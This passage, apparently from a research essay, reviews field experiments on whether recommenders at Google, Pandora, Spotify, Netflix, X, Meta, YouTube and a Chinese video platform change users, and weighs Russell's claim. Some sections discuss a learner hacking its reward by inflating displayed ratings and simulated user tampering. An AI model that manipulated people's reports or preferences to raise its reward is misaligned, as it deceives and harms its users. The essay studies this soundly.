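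This is strong evidence that past adverts caused the change. People whose browsers keep cookies for months may be unusual, but Hohnhold and colleagues argue that such a bias would be unlikely to track the quality of the adverts so reliably. The experiments measured the clicks of whole groups, not individuals' reasons for clicking. Still, the link with quality suggests that people learned what to expect from Google's adverts and gave them more or less attention accordingly. Nothing in the results suggests that people came to want different products.

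Google acted on the findings. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which adverts appear to account for each advert's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

Showing another mediocre advert may bring in a few clicks today, but it makes people less likely to click on later adverts. A system that learns only from immediate clicks would ignore that loss and show the advert anyway. Google's engineers discovered the loss through separate experiments, then built a prediction of it into the measure they use to judge changes to the system. That measure also favours changes that make people more willing to click, such as showing better adverts.

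However, showing fewer adverts does not always please users. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes a 2017 experiment with nearly 3 million search engine users. For two months, half of them saw fewer adverts in the most prominent positions, and that half used the search engine less. This fits Google's finding about quality, because only adverts that scored above a set threshold could appear in those positions, so users may have lost something useful.

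### Pandora's 21 months of audio adverts

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a much longer experiment at the internet radio service Pandora. It ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and included almost 35 million listeners, each of whom stayed in the same group throughout. Nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break. A larger control group kept the usual schedule.

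The heaviest schedule had slots for four times as many adverts as the lightest. The actual difference in adverts played was smaller, partly because Pandora sometimes had no suitable advert to play and partly because it changed the schedule only in its mobile app.

| Group | Adverts heard per hour | Listening in the final month (control = 100) | Total adverts heard (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
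| Lightest schedule | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Heaviest schedule | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the previous two. It probably overstates the heaviest group's total slightly, because the listening figures include paying subscribers, who hear no adverts.

Each extra advert per hour reduced Pandora listening in the final month by about 2.1%, mostly because people came back less. About 40% of the loss came from people who didn't listen at all that month, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and 18% from shorter listening on the days people did use the service.

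The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months and ended up about three times as large as a test of a month or two would have shown. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment that varied the number of adverts for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilize.

Goli and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay. People may take time to notice a small increase in adverts, and listening is partly a habit, which changes gradually. The experiment can't separate these. The groups were still hearing different numbers of adverts in the final month, so the 2.1% combines people's reaction to the current adverts with any lasting effect of earlier ones. The slow growth is good evidence that earlier adverts affected later listening, but it points to changed habits and a changed audience.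 Goli and colleagues did not measure tastes in music.

As at Google, the change in users reduced the system's later reward, but at Pandora the loss was too small to cancel the immediate gain. The group with the heaviest advert schedule listened about 3% less than the control group but still heard about a third more adverts. A learner given a fixed reward per advert would therefore have gained from the heavier schedule even over 21 months. Losing listeners would not itself have increased its reward, but the heavier schedule would have done so despite losing some of them.

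### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in 2019 with 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten recommended podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age band and country.

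The personalized shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9%. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Those who would have played some anyway played slightly fewer.

Among people who played at least one podcast, those with the personalized shelf scored 11.5% lower on a measure of variety across categories. Holtz and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal, because the shelf also changed who played podcasts. They also found signs of an effect on streams that people started elsewhere in the app, where both groups had the same recommendations. This suggests that the shelf influenced what people later looked for on their own.

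The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended. If people had developed a lasting taste for podcasts, the effects should have lasted without the shelf, so most of the increase probably came from drawing people's attention to shows that suited them. Two weeks may also be too short for a taste to form.

### Beliefs about films

A recommendation can change what someone expects of an item without changing what she likes. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. Their main analysis covers 1,006 users over six months in 2021.

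For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three equal sets, matched for predicted rating. The site could recommend films from only one set. It sometimes showed the user the title and poster of a film from the second set and asked what rating she expected to give it, which brought the film to her attention without recommending it. The third set was a control.

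Recommendations did more than the survey question to get people to watch a film. Users watched about 1.2% of the control films. In the researchers' preferred analysis, the attention from the survey question alone raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and a recommendation added another 1.8. In other analyses of the same data, a recommendation added between 0.6 and 1.3 points.

The evidence that recommendations did so by changing beliefs is weaker. The site asked users about some films before and after recommending them. On average, a recommendation neither made people more certain about a film nor moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. It did both for people who had been very uncertain, but the effects were small. For someone at the top of the uncertainty scale, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved her expected rating about 0.05 points closer to the prediction,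 on a five-point scale.

Aridor and colleagues point out that this test is conservative because it leaves out films that people watched soon after the recommendation, which may be the ones they changed their minds about most. Recommendations also led people to find out more about films, raising the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. But part of the extra viewing could come from attention, since a film among the top picks on the home page is probably more noticeable than one in a survey question.

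Information can also affect later choices. The researchers found some evidence that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, although a recommendation alone did not. People were also more likely to watch films they felt certain about. Someone who watches a western that a site recommended may choose more westerns because she now knows what to expect from them. Her click log would look the same if the first film had given her a new taste for westerns.

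### When a displayed prediction changes the rating

MovieLens normally shows its predicted rating beside each film, but the researchers left it out of their survey. They had good reason to do so, because seeing a number first can pull people's own estimates towards it, an effect known as anchoring. In experiments with recommender ratings, Cosley and colleagues in 2003 and Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013 found that displayed predictions pulled users' own ratings towards them.

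Anchoring, in which seeing a predicted rating pulls a person's own rating toward it, biases the data of any learner that trains on those ratings. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the site shows her a prediction of 4, which moves her rating 30% of the way toward it, to 3.3. The site then records an error of 0.7 stars instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is.

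Retraining can still correct the mistake in this simple case. If the site replaces its prediction with the latest rating, similar viewers see 3.3 and give 3.09, and the next prediction is close to 3.

The effect on incentives depends on the reward. Inflating predictions doesn't help a learner trained for accuracy, since its error is zero only at 3 stars. A learner that is rewarded for high ratings and can choose the number displayed would show 5 stars for everything. The same viewer would then give the film 3.6 stars. If she likes it no better than before, the learner has hacked its reward by changing the rating she reports without changing her tastes.

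### The Netflix experiment

A much larger test took place at Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the initial recommender, while the other group received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements included new model designs, better input data, and changes to how much weight the system gave to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings.

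The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Recommendations and plays both shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half.

Aridor and colleagues attribute this to better matching. A recommender has plenty of data on hits, so it tends to recommend them when it can't predict well what someone likes. A better model can predict from the same data that a particular person would prefer something less famous. Consistent with this explanation, people started a larger share of viewing sessions from recommendations and watched 1.3% more titles for at least 15 minutes. The share of plays that received a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because people were trying titles they would otherwise have skipped.

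But the researchers' model assumes that each person's tastes stay fixed, and the experiment did not measure tastes or beliefs. The gains held steady or grew over the 60 days, which could mean that viewers were changing, but Netflix was also adding improvements throughout. The two groups were using different recommenders whenever the researchers compared them, so they couldn't separate a change in the viewers from the immediate effect of better suggestions. Netflix could do so with Google's method, by giving both groups the same recommender afterwards and checking whether they still chose differently.

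## Do live feeds change people's political views?

Google, Pandora and Netflix recorded only what people clicked on, heard or watched. Experiments on political feeds usually also survey people about their views. Most randomized evidence on whether feeds change people's minds concerns politics, partly because critics fear that ranking posts by engagement divides people, and partly because political scientists already had standard survey questions. On a "feeling thermometer", for example, people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards a party. The gap between someone's ratings of their own party and the other party is a common measure of affective polarization, or hostility between rival partisans. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the last four decades.

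Social media companies rank posts largely by the engagement they expect, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Changing someone's political opinions does not in itself add to a feed's reward, because a user who turns against a politician may click on as many posts as before.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment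 switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching on the algorithm raised an engagement index by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 56th. Their answers to political questions also became more conservative.

| Feed before → during the experiment | Priorities shared with Republicans | Investigations of Trump unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
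|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The priority people gave to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, for example because they saw them as an attempt to stop his campaign, rose by 5.5 points. The share with a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fell by 7.4 points. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in positive views of Zelensky runs from 1.8 to 13 points.

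The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about current issues may change faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political measures. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because about three times as many people began on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off made them 0.02 more conservative, which was not distinguishable from zero.

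The table also shows that people who had the algorithm for only seven weeks ended up close to those who had used it all along, and that people who gave it up for seven weeks stayed close to them. Both results are consistent with early exposure having a lasting effect, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Why leaving the algorithm might not undo its effect

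Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer from news organizations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

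People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, who would still have appeared in their chronological feed if they had switched back. Among participants who ran the extension at the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

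This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Someone who had already become more conservative might follow conservative activists for that reason, so the new accounts could be a result of the change in opinion as well as a cause. An opinion can also persist without the feed, since someone convinced by an argument doesn't need to keep hearing it. The researchers could have tested the explanation by switching some of the newly exposed people back to the chronological feed and removing the accounts they had just followed, but the experiment ended after the first switch.

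The people who began on the chronological feed may also be unusual, because they had to choose it. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over their feeds might also react differently to the algorithm. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that they hadn't expected the effects to go so clearly in one direction. The asymmetry therefore needs to be replicated, preferably on another platform.

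The shifts occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, so Democrats may have been less receptive to those posts. The difference between the groups is only suggestive, because the sample was too small to compare them reliably.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An earlier and much larger experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no political effects. The researchers worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

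The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On both, people also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. None of this significantly changed their affective polarization, positions on issues or political knowledge. According to Tech Policy Press's guide to the study, the researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce people's knowledge of the campaign.

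This is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months did not greatly change these users' politics, but weaker evidence that the algorithm had never influenced them. The participants were existing users, so any effect from before the study could have persisted, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest happened on X.

Fortune (2023) reports that participants who lost Meta's algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so some of them replaced one algorithm with another. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the comparison was therefore with an algorithm set to limit such claims more than usual. This matters most for the findings about misinformation,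 but it also makes the political result harder to apply to ordinary times.

### YouTube and a copy of it

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In the first three experiments, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four suggestions drawn from YouTube's real recommendations. A "balanced" system offered two videos from each side of the debate. A "slanted" system offered three on the same side as the video just watched and one on the other. People watched up to five videos, for about 23 minutes on average.

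The slanted system changed what people watched, but the surveys found little change in their opinions. The share of liberal videos watched rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Even people choosing at random would have picked more videos from one side, because the list contained more of them. A company looking only at its viewing logs might therefore mistake this shift for users becoming more partisan.

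Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They found no significant effect of the slanted system in most comparisons. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos. Participants saw fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Increasing the extremity made no detectable difference, though moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative. The researchers also found that YouTube's actual recommendations on these topics did not become more extreme from one video to the next.

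The first three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the opinion scale, so they rule out large immediate changes but not small ones. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X would equal 0.03 on this scale, close to the smallest effect the experiments could detect. Liu and colleagues also say that months or years of exposure might have effects that a single session doesn't, and that a small group of vulnerable people could be affected without changing the average.

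*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer experiment on the real YouTube, with 2,142 frequent users over a month. For two weeks, a browser extension added videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels to one group's viewing histories by playing them in the background. YouTube then recommended more news to this group, and they watched more of it. Both changes continued after the extension stopped. But the final survey found no effect on political participation, affective polarization or the accuracy of people's beliefs.

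Here too, viewing changed without a matching change in attitudes, and this experiment ran long enough to show that the change in viewing lasted. The experiment doesn't show whether partisan recommendations could polarize people over the same period, because the added videos were chosen to be balanced.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked only one kind of content on X. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four.

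An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments, which 1,256 people completed during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension altered the treated groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

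People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than the control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. But the uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect.

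The two opposite treatments had opposite effects, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. Most participants also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it didn't measure whether the change lasted. In surveys within the feed, hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, but those effects had disappeared by the final survey.

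Stray and colleagues tested a similar approach for longer. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Averaged over all five, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party on a feeling thermometer by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

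The effect is small, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes, most of which showed no significant change. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the result agrees with the week-long experiment. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect might have been larger if it had also changed the feeds on people's phones.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Length of exposure | Political result |
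|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm, on or off | 7 weeks | More conservative views when switched on, no change when switched off |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm, off | 3 months | No significant change |
| Liu and colleagues | Slant of video suggestions | About 23 minutes | Little or no change |
| Yu and colleagues | News in YouTube viewing history | 2 weeks | No significant change |
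| Piccardi and colleagues | Position of hostile posts on X | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | Slightly less affective polarization |

The results for X and Meta can be reconciled. Both studies found that switching an algorithm off had no significant political effect, and only the X study switched one on for people who had been avoiding it. As further evidence for lasting effects, Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less polarized. Leaving Facebook removes the accounts people had come to follow, but it also removes everything else on the platform, so the experiment can't show that those accounts were responsible.

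X's algorithm showed people slightly more political content than the chronological feed did, while the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram showed them less. The same switch between feeds therefore had opposite effects on how much political content people saw in the two experiments, and the findings from X in 2023 may not apply to other platforms or even to X today.

Length of exposure probably explains some of the difference between the X study and the video experiments, but it can't explain all of it, because a week of re-ranking changed feelings about the other party and three months without Meta's algorithm did not. The re-ranking experiment removed nearly all of one kind of hostile content. Meta's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy ones, so any effects may have offset each other.

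The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked mainly about one policy at a time, and a person's view of the minimum wage may not change when their feelings about political opponents do. The X study found a change in opinions on current events but not in affective polarization. This doesn't contradict the re-ranking results because, judging by its published figures, the X study had a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations on its combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found.

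Together, these experiments make it likely that what a feed shows can change some political views, by a small amount on average. They give less support to the idea that recommendations generally push people towards extremes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation assumes that opposing items always polarize users, which looks particularly doubtful as a general claim. Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that showed people more content from the other side have found both increases and decreases in polarization.

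### Did the feeds gain from changing people?

On X, switching on the algorithmic feed increased engagement and changed people's political opinions, but the change in opinions may not have caused the increase in engagement. The algorithmic feed contained more entertainment, and its posts had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. People could have used X more for those reasons without changing their opinions. The researchers did not test whether the people whose views shifted were the ones who engaged more.

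The re-ranking experiments compare polarization with engagement more directly. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X when they showed people more or fewer hostile posts. Likes and reposts did move slightly in the direction expected if hostile posts were more engaging, so a larger experiment might find a small effect. Stray and colleagues, with many more people, found that their less polarizing rankings increased time on X by about 19 seconds a day but reduced it by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit. A learner rewarded for time spent would therefore have been pushed slightly toward these rankings on X and away from them on the other two platforms. But time spent might have changed because people liked or disliked the posts, not because their feelings about the other party had changed.

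All six studies compare kinds of feed, or kinds of content within a feed. None compares a feed that keeps learning with a frozen copy of the same feed, and none shows that a learner received reward for shifting anyone's views. X's algorithm could have had the same effect with fixed weights, because a fixed rule that favours popular posts and activists would also introduce people to new accounts. The recommendations in the YouTube experiment could also have changed without any learning, because a model with fixed weights can recommend different videos when a user's history changes.

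## Is the learner itself responsible for lasting changes in its users?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already change their users. He reasons that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks gets more of them by making people more predictable than by showing them what they already like, because it can then pick items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

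The argument needs three things to be true:

1. What the algorithm shows people changes what they want.
2. People who have changed in this way bring in more clicks.
3. Training strengthens the algorithm's tendency to cause the change because of those extra clicks.

Each of these could be true without the next. The experiment on X supports the first for some political opinions. Simulated user tampering shows that the third can happen when designers build the first two into the simulation. There is much less evidence about the second and third on real services.

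Users who become more predictable don't necessarily click more. Suppose a reader wants sport on half her visits and politics on the other half, and the site can't tell which she wants on a given visit. It gets a click half the time. If she comes to want only politics, it gets a click every time. But if she loses interest in both, she is just as predictable and never clicks.

The third claim also depends on the kind of learner. Russell's description fits a recommender that plans ahead, or one tuned by an outer loop, better than one that maximizes only immediate clicks.

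### The debate over Russell's claim

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, put the question to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it should be lost in the noise, and should be small beside the gain from showing people what they already like.

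A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. Extreme political posts attract clicks immediately, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows them. People who see them become more extreme and click on more of them. This cycle could radicalize people even if training never rewarded the algorithm for radicalizing them. In that case, Russell's first two claims would be true but the third would be false.

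Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it doesn't matter whether an algorithm changes people "intentionally", because training will favour models that change preferences if doing so is a good way to reduce training loss. reallyeli agreed to drop the word and asked instead whether training would still produce a model that shows extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets immediate clicks. The question seems well framed, since an experiment could in principle answer it.

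reallyeli also suggested such an experiment. The algorithm would choose between an item that many people click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarizes those who do. A myopic learner has no reason to prefer the second. The simulated recommender that polarized its readers did choose items of that kind, but none of the field experiments described so far gave a real recommender the same choice.

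Other commenters defended Russell. A commenter named nora argued that if people's preferences are malleable and algorithms are strong enough to detect this, there is strong pressure towards changing those preferences, and thought both conditions likely. Flodorner pointed to Facebook's use of reinforcement learning for notifications. These replies give reasons to think an incentive exists, but no evidence that any system has changed its users' preferences because of it.

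Ozzie Gooen argued more broadly that news channels seem to change what their audiences want, so a recommender that steers people to such channels will also change what they want. zdgroff answered that this takes prolonged exposure, and that the clicks earned directly by all those recommendations should far outweigh any extra clicks from the change in the viewer. That is probably true of total clicks, but training compares one choice with another. If two videos are equally likely to get a click now, a small later gain could still decide between them, provided the learner can detect it.

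They also disagreed about what counts as a change in preferences. In zdgroff's view, someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches its other videos has gained information, not a new taste. Gooen thought the two were hard to distinguish, and asked whether people's views on abortion would be a matter of information or taste.

### A campaign to send people to bed

A large experiment shows how hard that distinction is to make in practice. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

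The platform ranks videos by a personalized score, which combines predictions of how long the user will watch and whether she will like or share the video. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a constant to the scores of the sleep reminders for a random 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. This bonus made a reminder more likely to appear without guaranteeing it. The platform switched the bonus off for each user once a reminder had appeared in her feed.

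Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 users from the treated group and 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The treated group used the app 14.75% more late at night during the campaign, and 2.18% more overall.

The effects outlasted the campaign. The table uses weekly totals, which give slightly lower figures for the campaign week.

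| Week | Increase in late-night use | Increase in total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| 1 week later | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% | Not significant |

The late-night increase is statistically clear in every week. The increase in total use after the campaign is borderline, and from the seventh week it is indistinguishable from noise.

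Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase. Two checks support this. Among the third of the sample who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, the treated and control groups behaved alike. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the altered ranking did not cover, also did not change.

Most treated users never received a reminder, so the average effect implies a much larger one on those who got a reminder only because of the bonus. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign week, although at most one video in their feed had changed. They call the effects unusually large for so small a change, and the result needs replication.

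The reminders may have worked as intended on a few people. Among those who had not used the app late at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Did the recommender learn from the responses?

Luo and colleagues think the lasting effect came from the recommender. On their account, the campaign showed users celebrity content that the system had been undersupplying. Users watched it, and the system learned from their responses and kept serving more of what they liked after the bonus ended.

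The researchers could not observe any training, so they infer it from changes in the feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommended videos was 3.9% larger for treated users than for the control group, a rise from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books and cars fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment.

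People became more likely to play the videos recommended to them in almost every category, and the increase was no larger for categories related to celebrities. The researchers had considered whether the reminders simply advertised celebrity content, but that should have produced a larger increase in those categories. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They acknowledge that people might instead have become more willing to watch anything on the app, although their viewing of live broadcasts did not change, which counts against this.

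This is reasonable evidence that the two groups received different recommendations after the campaign, but the difference could have other explanations. The platform takes the time of day into account when it scores videos. If treated users were awake later for any reason, and the app recommends more games at 2 a.m. than at noon, their feeds would contain more games even if the system had learned nothing new about them. The longer nights would then have changed the feeds, rather than the feeds causing the longer nights. Comparing the groups' feeds at the same hour would help to test this.

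Some results also fit the researchers' account poorly. Celebrity entertainment should have gained the most, but its share rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, well behind games. Luo and colleagues also expected celebrity recommendations to increase most among people who had previously received a moderate amount of them. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

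Even if the system responded to what people watched, its weights may have been fixed, and its responses may have differed only because it received different viewing histories. The gap between the groups must come from something specific to each user, either the recorded history or the list of numbers that represents that user in the model. Training that changed the weights shared by all users would have affected both groups, so it can't explain the gap. The platform retrains its models in batches, so either source is possible, but only an update to the weights would count as continued learning.

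### Discovery or a new taste?

Luo and colleagues treat the episode as the discovery of demand that already existed. In their mathematical model, a person has a fixed taste θ for a kind of content, the feed contains a share λ of it, and how much she watches depends on

match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

In the simplest version, viewing equals the match. If a user's taste is 0.9 and the feed's share is 0.5, she watches 0.84. She seldom sees this content, so the system gets little evidence of how much she likes it. Because updates carry a penalty, the system leaves the feed unchanged. Temporarily boosting this content supplies the evidence. If the system then raises the share to 0.85, she watches 0.9975 and continues to after the boost ends.

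The model explains how a brief campaign could have a lasting effect, but it can't show that people's tastes stayed the same, because it assumes they did. Its formula also gives the platform no advantage from changing tastes, since a perfectly matched person watches the same amount whether her taste is 0.1 or 0.9.

The results give discovery mixed support. If the system had corrected a mistake about what people like, the benefit should have lasted, yet the late-night effect shrank by about three quarters in eight weeks. The gain should also have appeared at all hours, unless people enjoy celebrities mainly at night, but it was concentrated between 1 and 5 a.m. A habit of staying up late that people picked up during the campaign week and slowly lost would fit both facts at least as well. Luo and colleagues reject habit because it would not reshape feeds across so many categories, but staying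 up later could do that if the app recommends different things at night.

A habit of staying up late is also different from a new taste in videos. To test whether the users had changed or the recommender was sustaining the effect, the platform could have reset some treated users' profiles to their state before the campaign. If those users had kept staying up late, that would have shown that the users had changed. If they had returned to their old hours while the other treated users had not, that would have shown that the recommender was sustaining the effect. Google's experiments on advert blindness similarly gave both groups the same adverts afterwards.

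Discovery can also lead to a new taste. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, review psychological research in which behaviour comes first and a preference grows out of it. Someone might start watching videos because she already likes the actor in them, then come to enjoy the format and look for more of it. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal proof that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine both her preferences and how rationally she pursues them. If someone watches until 3 a.m., her log is the same whether she values the videos more than sleep or values sleep more but fails to act on it.

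Whichever reading is right, the experiment doesn't support the last step of Russell's argument. People at the company chose to boost the reminders; the recommender didn't learn to do it. If the recommender did update afterwards, it got engagement by showing people what they had recently watched, and nothing indicates that training rewarded it for having changed them. The experiment does suggest that a system that keeps adapting can prolong the effects of a temporary change, even when the change was meant to have the opposite effect.

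### Why viewing logs rarely settle the question

Without an experiment, it is harder to tell whether the learner caused lasting changes in its users, because models of the feedback loop between a recommender and its users produce similar-looking behaviour even when they make opposite assumptions about taste.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each user picks one item per round, based on how much she expects to like it and how high it appears in her list. To be chosen, an item in tenth place has to appeal to her more than six times as much as the top item. After ten rounds, the program trains a recommender on everyone's choices, then retrains it after each of the next 90 rounds.

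Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Under every recommender except a random one, similar users' choices overlapped more than they would have if each person had received ideal recommendations. This excess overlap grew with repeated retraining, but it was mild and soon faded when the program trained the recommender only once. The users who converged most also tended to benefit least from their choices.

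The recommender learned from choices that its own lists had influenced, then offered similar users increasingly similar lists. An analyst who saw only these users' logs might mistakenly conclude that their tastes were becoming more alike.

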